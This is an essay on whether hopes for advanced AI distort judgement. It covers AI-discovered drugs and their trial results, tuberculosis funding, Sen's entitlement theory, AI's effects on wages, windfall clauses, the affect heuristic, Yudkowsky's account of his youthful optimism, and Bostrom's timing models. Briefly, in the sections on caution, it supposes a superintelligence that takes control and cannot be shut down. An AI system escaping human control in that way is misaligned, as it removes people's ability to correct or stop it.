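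In the phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2, doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. The doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those taking the placebo.

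That is encouraging, because the disease normally makes this measure decline, but each group had only about 18 patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60-milligram group and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. Together, these imply a margin of error of roughly 130 millilitres for the difference of about 119 between the groups, so chance could still explain it.

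In July 2026 Insilico announced a phase 3 trial in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. If enrolment takes the industry's usual 16 months, the results will come around the end of 2028. Insilico designed the drug in a year and a half and had its candidate by early 2021, so testing will have taken nearly eight years by then.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for the existing drug Sotyktu, and the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027. People dispute whether it would count as the first AI drug, because its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics. Both pills block the same enzyme,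 so the result is good evidence that a better-designed molecule can help patients a great deal, but it does not show that AI can work out what causes a disease.

There have been failures too. PharmaVoice reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond phase 1, and that Recursion cut back its list of drugs after disappointing results, including for its lead drug. But another Recursion drug has reduced precancerous bowel polyps by a median of 43% in three months, in a trial due to end in 2027.

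Most drugs fail, however people find them, so success rates are more informative than single cases. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* recounts the best-known analysis, from the Boston Consulting Group, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (about 87%) succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2. The historical rates are about 50% for phase 1 and about 40% for phase 2. Ten results are far too few to show that AI makes no difference in phase 2, since they are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%.

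Newer data show the same pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' programmes that used AI with similar companies' programmes that did not. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed phase 1, substantially more than the others, but they did no better in phase 2. Too few had gone through phase 3 to analyse. Success rates across the industry had not changed.

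The likely reason is that phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI can learn chemistry from a huge amount of data, but nobody has comparable data on what causes most diseases. Some of the advantage in phase 1 may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the objection that most AI programmes work on well-studied biology, where drugs are less likely to cause unexpected safety problems.

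### Whether AI could shorten the trials

Optimists reply that better drug candidates and better prediction would shorten trials as well. As Amodei argued, a trial of a drug with a larger effect needs fewer patients. If a company needed a quarter as many and recruited them at the usual rate, enrolment would take four months instead of 16. Software could also pick out the patients most likely to respond. But neither change would reduce the time each patient must spend on the drug. Rentosertib's patients would still need their 52 weeks, unless regulators accepted an earlier sign of benefit.

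Fewer failed drugs might help more than shorter trials, because people with an incurable disease have to wait while one drug after another fails. Santoro (2026), in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, cites the Boston Consulting Group's estimate that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. At that rate, companies would need to put about 6 to 11 drugs into trials for each one that succeeds, instead of 10 to 20.

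If AI could predict which targets matter, the number would fall much further. Santoro considers it an open question whether AI can do this, and the phase 2 results so far show no sign that it can. But most of the drugs that finished phase 2 in 2025 were designed before ChatGPT existed, so the results are little evidence of what the systems of 2026 could do. Because drugs take so long to get through phase 2, nobody will have good evidence on those systems for years.

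### Tuberculosis, a disease with a cure

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, and a course of antibiotics cures most people who have it. UN News' *TB cases fall for first time since pandemic* (2025) gives a treatment success rate of 88%. Yet about 1.13 million people died of it in 2025, according to World Health Organization figures in Shetty's *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (2026). An estimated 10.6 million fell ill that year, according to 王's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (2026).

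Deaths were 4% lower than in 2024 and 35% lower than in 2015, and timely treatment has saved about 86 million lives since 2000. But the rate of new cases has fallen by only 14% since 2015, short of the 50% fall governments were aiming for by 2025.

Many people with tuberculosis never receive antibiotics. Health services diagnosed about 8.3 million people in 2024, or 78% of those who fell ill, according to AP's *Global tuberculosis diagnoses rise to a record, but deaths fall, WHO reports* (2025). About 2.3 million went undiagnosed. Smith notes in *WHO report* (2026) that costs to patients and their households are a major barrier to diagnosis and treatment. A day labourer may lose wages for every trip to a clinic, even if the pills are free.

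Work against tuberculosis is also short of money. The world spent $6.6 billion on preventing, diagnosing and treating the disease in 2025, which is 30% of the $22 billion a year that governments are supposed to reach by 2027. Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in 2025, according to Santoro, and the $5 billion it announced in November 2026 is about three-quarters of the world's 2025 spending on tuberculosis. The comparison shows that AI medicine attracts money far more easily than a curable disease of the poor, though it would be unfair to blame Isomorphic, whose investors would hardly have paid for clinics in rural India otherwise.

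More intelligence could still save many of these people. Since 2021 the WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which helps where there are no radiologists. A vaccine that reliably protected adults would help even more, because vaccinating someone takes only one or two visits, while treatment takes months. According to Anthropic's page, poor-quality care causes roughly 5 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries, and lack of access to care causes another 3.6 million. An AI that helped nurses make better decisions could prevent some of the 5 million deaths, but it would do much less about the 3.6 million unless somebody also paid for the clinic, the transport and the drugs.

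### Sen and the Bengal famine

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he examined the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. The official inquiry had put much of the blame on a shortage of rice. Sen calculated that the food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

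The people who died had lost the means to buy food. War spending pushed up prices, and the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. Farm labourers' wages rose far less, and fishermen's and barbers' earnings also bought much less rice. Sharecroppers did better because they took their pay in rice. Many workers in Calcutta got subsidised rice and survived, although starving people from the countryside died in the city's streets.

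Sen used the word "entitlement" for what a person can legally obtain. It depends on what they own, including their ability to work, and on what they can get in exchange for it. People starve when their entitlement doesn't include enough food, even if the shops have food.

Some historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, think the crop figures were unreliable and the shortage was worse than Sen believed. If they are right, Bengal is a poor example of famine amid plenty, and a better harvest would have saved many lives. But even a serious shortage does not explain why labourers died and landowners did not.

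For most people, the ability to work is by far the most valuable thing they own. Advanced AI could make that ability less valuable while making goods much cheaper, and a household would be worse off if its wages fell further than its total living costs. Suppose a family earns $100 a day and spends $50 on rent and $50 on things that machines will one day make. If AI cuts the price of those things by 80% and the family's wages by 60%, the family has $40 to cover $60 of costs. It can no longer pay its rent, even though the economy produces more than ever. The family would be fine if it owned its home or a share of the machines.

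The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households own, and most people in poor countries own no shares. If today's shareholders end up owning the most valuable AI systems, cheap AI will not by itself give anyone else a claim on what those systems produce.

### What economists expect

Some economists think competition would spread the gains from AI. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that between 1948 and 2001 innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. This is good evidence that innovation makes goods cheaper, but weaker evidence that it benefits people whose incomes depend on the work it replaces.

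David Autor argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class* (2024) that AI could also help workers, by letting people with less training do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found some support for this in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of about 5,000 customer-support workers. Those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and inexperienced workers gained most.

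Autor's argument holds only while companies still need the worker. Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including customer support, had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed jobs. The assistant that makes beginners more productive may also lead companies to hire fewer of them.

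Daron Acemoglu doubts that the economic gains from AI will be large. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years (4.6%) by the average saving on each (14.4%), which gives a productivity rise of about 0.66% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other estimates into the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Acemoglu's figure now looks too low, because he based it on what AI could do in 2023. The formula also leaves out new products, such as a cure for Alzheimer's. But his other conclusion, that AI is likely to widen the gap between owners of capital and workers, does not depend on the size of the gains.

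The economic models that assume the most capable AI are also the most worrying for workers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages can rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, because people become more valuable in the tasks that remain. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse while output keeps growing. In a world of "radical abundance" like the one Hassabis describes, most people probably could not earn a share of the wealth and would need some other claim to it.

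### What would make the owners share

In the past, workers could claim a share of the wealth by striking or voting. Strikes give workers little leverage if machines can do the work, just as a ruler with AI soldiers has less to fear from a mutiny. Workers would then have to rely on laws, the owners' generosity, and promises the owners make before they are rich.

The best-known plan for such a promise is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues. An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world economic output. In the paper's example, a company would give away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of any above 10%.

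World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. A company whose profits equaled 2% of that, $2.4 trillion, would owe about $250 billion a year under the pledge, or some $30 for every person on Earth. Signing should cost a company little while such profits seem unlikely, and it would win the company goodwill. But a company could keep its profits low by spending the money on more computers. Altman's proposed tax on companies' market value would be harder to avoid in that way.

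A windfall clause would bind any company that signed it, but no leading AI company has publicly done so. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, under which its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. The foundation is better off under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, but worse off if profits are as large as those the windfall clause was meant for. The law prevents the foundation, as a charity, from handing its stake to private owners, but its board decides who benefits.

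Most other recent offers from AI companies are not binding. OpenAI's proposed national investment fund and Amodei's ideas about wage insurance and basic income are suggestions to governments. Anthropic has published an Economic Policy Framework on how governments could support workers and spread the benefits. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could be a huge sum, but they will choose the recipients.

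In September 2025 US Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund financed by AI companies, and a month later Senator Bernie Sanders called for a tax on robots. Congress has enacted neither. It did pass a law in July 2025 that puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. This gives people with no shares a small stake in the companies that may own the machines. But at a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, while Altman had in mind $13,500 for each adult every year. Taxpayers fund the accounts, and the law does not require AI companies to contribute anything extra.

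Nearly all of these government plans would also pay only Americans, since a national legislature has little reason to send the money abroad. The windfall clause was meant to benefit humanity as a whole. The $250 billion in the example above is about 16 times the yearly gap in tuberculosis funding, but a fund for American citizens, however large, would not help a patient in India or Nigeria.

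## Whether high hopes make people underrate the danger

A patient with a fatal disease may sensibly agree to an operation that a healthy person would refuse. Likewise, someone who thinks AI will cure Alzheimer's has reason to accept more danger from it than someone who expects only a better search engine. High hopes can therefore make people more willing to run a risk without any mistake in reasoning. They can also make people misjudge how large the risk is, and an observer can't easily tell which has happened.

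A simple formula helps to separate the two. Suppose a project has a probability p of failing, and brings a gain of B if it succeeds and a loss of L if it fails. The expected gain is (1 − p) × B and the expected loss is p × L. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if the expected gain is larger, which requires p to be below B/(B + L).

If failure would mean a loss of 9 units and success a gain of 1, the highest tolerable chance of failure is 1/10, or 10%. If success would mean a gain of 3 units, the highest tolerable chance is 3/12, or 25%. Two people who both put the chance of failure at 20% can therefore disagree about going ahead without either of them underrating the danger.

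Hope leads to a mistake if it exaggerates the value of success or lowers the estimate of the risk:

| Situation | Believed value of success | Tolerable risk | Believed risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success is worth 1, the risk is 20% | 1 | 10% | 20% | Stop, correctly |
| Success is worth 3, the risk is 20% | 3 | 25% | 20% | Go ahead, correctly |
| Success is worth 1, but promoters have exaggerated it | 3 | 25% | 20% | Go ahead, wrongly |
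| The risk is 20%, but enthusiasm makes it seem smaller | 1 | 10% | 8% | Go ahead, wrongly |

An enthusiast could make both mistakes at once. The appeal of the hoped-for benefits would then make a greater risk seem acceptable and also make the actual risk seem smaller.

### Judging risk and benefit by one feeling

Psychologists call the mistake in the last row the affect heuristic. People judge risks and benefits by one overall feeling, so something that seems very beneficial also seems safe.

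In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to explain an odd pattern in earlier surveys. People rated vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial. This is odd because societies tend to ban whatever is both dangerous and useless, so among the things they allow, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together.

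In one study, researchers asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. If people rely on a feeling when they have no time to think, hurrying them should strengthen the tendency to rate risk lower when they rate benefit higher. It did so for 19 of the 23 items. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 among the hurried students and close to zero among the others.

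Another experiment, with 213 students in Oregon, is more relevant to AI. The students read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, and each text discussed either benefits or risks. One text, on nuclear power's good safety record, lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't discuss benefits.

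Only about half of the texts changed the rating they were meant to change. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with a much larger sample of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about a technology's great benefits again lowered its perceived risk, by an average of 0.62 points out of ten, but reading that its benefits were small did not make it seem riskier.

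The 0.62 points are good evidence that praising what a technology can do makes it seem somewhat safer, but weaker evidence about why. As Efendic and colleagues point out, neither experiment showed that feelings caused the change. A reader who learns that a country depends on nuclear power might reason that its government would probably not allow this if the plants were very dangerous. That inference is fair for an old industry with inspectors and an accident record, but it would be poor for superintelligence, which nobody has yet had to regulate.

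For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 things that AI might do or bring about in the next decade. People thought many of these developments likely, but often associated them with high risks and limited benefits.

Even if people judged every item in the survey perfectly, high risk and low benefit would sometimes go together. For example, the items included AI raising living standards and AI perceiving humans as a threat, and the first really would be more useful and less dangerous than the second. The survey also gives some evidence against simple wishful thinking, because how good people thought a development would be was not significantly related to how likely they thought it was.

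*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that higher perceived benefit went with lower perceived risk among both AI experts and the general public. In both groups, benefits influenced people's overall opinion of AI more than risks did, but risks counted for significantly less with the experts. The paper suggests that familiarity makes AI less worrying, though people who were relaxed about the risks may also have been more likely to enter the field. The surveys cannot show whether the experts give risk too little weight or the public gives it too much.

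Many people are both hopeful and worried, including Amodei and the largest group in Pew's survey of 25 countries. So we can't assume that someone with high hopes has underrated the danger, although the experiments give us a reason to check.

### Leaving the problem to science

People might also see a danger clearly but still do less about it because they expect science to deal with it. Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens of the University of Amsterdam tested this with environmental problems. The British Psychological Society's *Want people to care about the environment?* (2014) describes their experiment, in which students read one of two newspaper articles. One praised medical advances and new technologies for fighting climate change. The other stressed that cancer remained unsolved and that technology could help the environment only to a limited extent.

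Students who read the hopeful article reported weaker environmental attitudes and intentions than those who read the gloomy one, measured by statements such as "I believe waste sorting is unnecessary". In another experiment, readers of the hopeful article chose to spend less on air filters for a factory. They were also less likely to choose organic products, but that difference was only marginally significant.

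Meijers and Rutjens explain this by compensatory control, the idea that people who think science has things under control feel less need to act themselves. Scientific American's *Trust in Science Reduces Concerns about Climate Change* reports some support for this explanation. Simply getting students to think about order rather than disorder also made them less willing to behave in environmentally friendly ways.

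The experiments compared a hopeful article with a gloomy one, so the difference between the groups may have come as much from the gloomy article motivating its readers as from the hopeful one relaxing the others. The students also made hypothetical decisions, and nobody checked how they behaved at home. Part of their reaction may have been reasonable, since anyone who expects technology to stop climate change has less reason to take shorter showers.

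None of the articles was about superintelligence, but if the effect carries over, people who expect AI to end disease within ten years may see less point in paying for tuberculosis clinics now. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people each year, so underfunding the clinics would be a serious mistake even if the AI came on time, and a worse one if it came late.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

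In a series of essays from 2008, Yudkowsky describes in detail how hope affected his judgement of AI as a teenager in the 1990s.

According to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Eliezer Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life trying to create one. He already thought that everyone, himself included, needed more intelligence. The idea made intelligence seem an even greater blessing than he had realised, and he came to believe that not even the speed of light would limit a superintelligence.

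Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "happy death spiral" for a process in which people who admire an idea find it easier to believe other good things about it. Each new belief makes them admire the idea more, until they believe good things that are false. The affect heuristic, the tendency to judge things by how one feels about them, could produce such a spiral if each favourable judgement strengthened the feeling behind the next one.

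Yudkowsky formed the belief that mattered most when somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so he concluded that a superintelligence would necessarily be supremely moral. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts this. In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky had set the risk from a badly motivated machine at zero, so it made no difference how bad failure would be.

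By 1997 he was trying to prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument:

1. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally good, so this possibility cannot affect any decision and we can ignore it.
2. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on what it is, and the question is probably too hard for them.
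3. We therefore need a superintelligence to answer it.
4. If the superintelligence wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right, in which case nobody could object to building it.

The argument overlooks the possibility that a machine could work out what is right and not care. Yudkowsky later explained that he had assumed, without noticing, that any mind would feel bound by a moral truth once it had found one. He was good at finding flaws and thinks he could have found this one if he had wanted to. But he held conclusions he liked to a lower standard, asking only whether he was allowed to believe them, rather than whether he was forced to, as he did with conclusions he disliked.

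Eliezer Yudkowsky had doubts about molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, before he had them about AI. In 1997 or 1998 he followed a debate in which other enthusiasts claimed that defending against its misuse would be easy. He thought this was foolish, and realised that the technology might cause human extinction. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls wondering how he could have missed something so obvious, and deciding that he must have been "too emotionally attached to the benefits" he expected.

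He did not then revisit the conclusions he had reached in that state of mind. He decided that AI had to go ahead at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had planned all along to build AI as fast as possible, and now he had a new reason.

The new reason was reasonable, because if another technology threatens everybody and AI could protect us from it, delaying AI is dangerous too. But Yudkowsky had just discovered that his hopes had kept him from seeing one danger, and he did not ask whether they were also keeping him from seeing a danger in AI itself. He realized only later that they were.

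Yudkowsky's memoir shows that high hopes can make even a clever person underrate the danger, though he knew that theories must be testable and that rationalising is forbidden, but a single case can't show how common this is. He warns that memory is fallible and says rereading what he wrote at the time would be too painful, so we are relying on what he remembered a decade later. By then he had also become a prominent advocate of caution, and people who change sides are often hard on their former selves.

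Yudkowsky's attachment to the belief also doesn't explain why it was wrong. Some philosophers with no stake in AI have argued that a fully rational being would be moral. If they are right, the young Yudkowsky reached a true conclusion for bad reasons.

### What delay costs

Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because he thought lives were at stake. If AI is going to prevent deaths, some people will die because it came too late, and any sensible decision has to take them into account.

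Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculates what may be the largest loss anyone has attributed to delay. He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars, and that an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential human lives.

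Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would lose only a small part of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. On this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.

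This conclusion depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist. Bostrom noted in the same paper that someone who cared mainly about people already alive would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die of old age while waiting.

Bostrom returned to that narrower view 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's is today, giving them about another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would lengthen the average remaining life of people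 alive today as long as the chance that it killed them all was below 97%.

The threshold formula gives the same answer, since the gain is 1,360 years, the loss is 40, and 1,360/1,400 is 97%. The tolerable risk depends heavily on how large a gain people expect. In one case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, success adds only 20 years to people's lives, and the tolerable risk falls to 20/60, or 33%. The 97% figure is therefore of little use to anyone who doubts that AI can abolish ageing.

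In practice, people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom calculates the best delay for various levels of risk and rates of safety progress. Some of his results are below, with a column in which each future year counts 3% less than the one before:

| Risk at the start | Yearly reduction in that risk | Best delay if all years count equally | Best delay if later years count less |
|---|---|---|---|
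| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | None | None | Never launch |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

In the fourth row, caring slightly less about the distant future changes the advice from launching at once to never launching. People rarely agree about how to value the years after 2100, so a result this sensitive to that value cannot settle much about whether to launch.

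The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the correct average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If we put 0.75% into Bostrom's equation, the best delay in the top row rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, though still years, because today's population would die at a faster rate as it aged.

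In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He tentatively suggests "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until developers can build the system, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn most during that pause because they could study the real system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful developers. Replying to comments on the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

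The 2003 and 2026 papers reach different conclusions because they count different people, so they are consistent with each other. Even among people alive today, the best date depends on who is choosing. An 80-year-old with cancer and a healthy 20-year-old could agree on every probability and still reasonably disagree about how long to wait.

The risk worth taking also depends on the type of benefit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer each year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If the value of extra money declines fairly slowly as people get richer, it is best to run the AI for 40 years. People would then be 55 times as rich, if they survived a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money declines faster, as economists often assume, it is best to stop after four and a half years, by which point the total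 risk is about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start in either case.

Jones finds that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, but additional years of good health don't lose their value so quickly. The hope for cures, if it is well founded, can therefore justify much more danger than the hope for wealth. In surveys, it is also the most popular hope.

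### When caution costs lives

Fear can distort judgement in the same way as hope. In the experiment by Efendic and colleagues, reading about a technology's risks lowered its perceived benefits by about one point out of ten, while reading about its benefits lowered its perceived risks by 0.62 points. This suggests that someone frightened of AI may underrate what it could do for the sick. It doesn't prove that fear is the stronger influence, because the texts about risk may have been more persuasive. People could presumably also fall into a fearful version of Yudkowsky's spiral, in which each alarming belief makes the next one more plausible.

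Drug approval is the usual example of caution that kills people. *Raised in Technophilia* starts with the best case for slow approval, which is thalidomide. Many pregnant women took this sedative for morning sickness, and it caused malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide, but in only 17 in the United States, where few women received it. Yudkowsky then asks how many Americans have died waiting for drugs that turned out to be safe. He cites an estimate that the American regulator's longer approval process prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes between 20,000 and 120,000.

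That wide range shows the estimate is rough, and Yudkowsky took it from someone else. Even at the low end, though, the delay does four times as much harm as it prevents. The estimate also leaves out drugs that companies never developed because approval would have taken too long or cost too much.

Regulators who want to avoid criticism will tend to be too careful, even if they have no bad intentions. The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide knew what had happened and whom to blame, but the family of a man who dies a year before his drug reaches the market may never learn that the drug existed.

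This is a good argument for approving AI-designed drugs faster when the evidence for them is strong, as Amodei has proposed. It is a much weaker argument for hurrying towards superintelligence, because the possible loss is so much larger. A harmful drug's victims will be a small part of the population, and a regulator can withdraw the drug, but it might be impossible to shut down a superintelligence that had taken control.

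Yudkowsky grew up on stories of people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines, and the stories taught him to distrust anyone who warned about a new technology. Those opponents were wrong, but we can learn little from their mistakes about how to treat a machine that might kill everyone, because no vaccine or steam engine could have done that.

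## Whether utopian promises distort public debate and policy

Yudkowsky's youthful hopes mainly affected his own plans, but a president or the head of a large company who promises utopia can affect what millions of people expect from AI and demand from their governments. Critics claim that such promises crowd out discussion of the harm AI already does, give politicians and companies an excuse to neglect other problems, and eventually destroy public trust.

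We can test each claim. If promises distract from present harms, people who hear them should care less about biased software or lost jobs. If promises serve as excuses, some decisions would have gone differently without them. If promises destroy trust, trust should fall after they go unmet, mostly among people who believed them.

### Whether talk of the future crowds out present harms

Critics have mostly blamed predictions of doom for distorting public debate. In 2023, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, *Nature*'s editors complained that talk of extinction was getting in the way of dealing with the dangers AI already poses. Promises of utopia could have the same effect, since they also direct attention to the future.

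Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for such distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Different groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, the harm it does now, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

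Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the average ratings. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
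| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If fear of catastrophe crowded out other worries, the last three rows should be negative. The only negative figure is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its margin of error was about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants in that study also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

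This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about utopian promises, because although one group read about AI's benefits, the article's main text gives no estimate of how this affected their worry about present harms. Hopeful headlines might reduce worry more than frightening ones do, since Efendic and colleagues found that praising a technology's benefits made it seem safer.

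The study also cannot show what years of coverage would do, because participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Readers might stay just as worried about biased software while editors and legislators spent less time on it. Hoes qualified her claim when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

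Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI's future favoured certain kinds of regulation and made the alternatives look unworkable or even anti-American.

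She compares this with a case that the political theorist Langdon Winner described. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that helped large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on it, many people dismissed the critics as opponents of technology. Nobody had promised that the harvester would bring about a utopia, so a general faith in progress can be enough to make people ignore those who lose out.

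Leach's evidence shows who got to speak, but it can't show what the senators would have done if they had heard other witnesses. The hearings also covered present harms, since one of the six was about journalism and another about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in elections. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Legislators acted on this harm even though utopian promises were plentiful by then, but the harm was easy to see and almost nobody defended it.

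### Betting on AI to solve the climate problem

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave critics their favourite example of a promise used as an excuse. At an AI summit in October 2024, he said that AI's energy demand would swamp any savings from conservation, according to Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*. He thought the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". ITPro reports that he concluded he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies.

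Schmidt's conclusion doesn't follow, even if he is right that governments will miss their climate goals. Every extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, so missing a goal by a lot is worse than missing it by a little.

His claim that AI could save more emissions than it causes has better support. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. It also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, for example to run factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut emissions by the equivalent of about 5% of the energy sector's total in 2035. But the agency saw no sign that companies were adopting these applications widely enough. Constraining data centres need not prevent such savings. A rule that data centres must run on clean power would make AI somewhat more expensive, but grid operators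 could still use AI.

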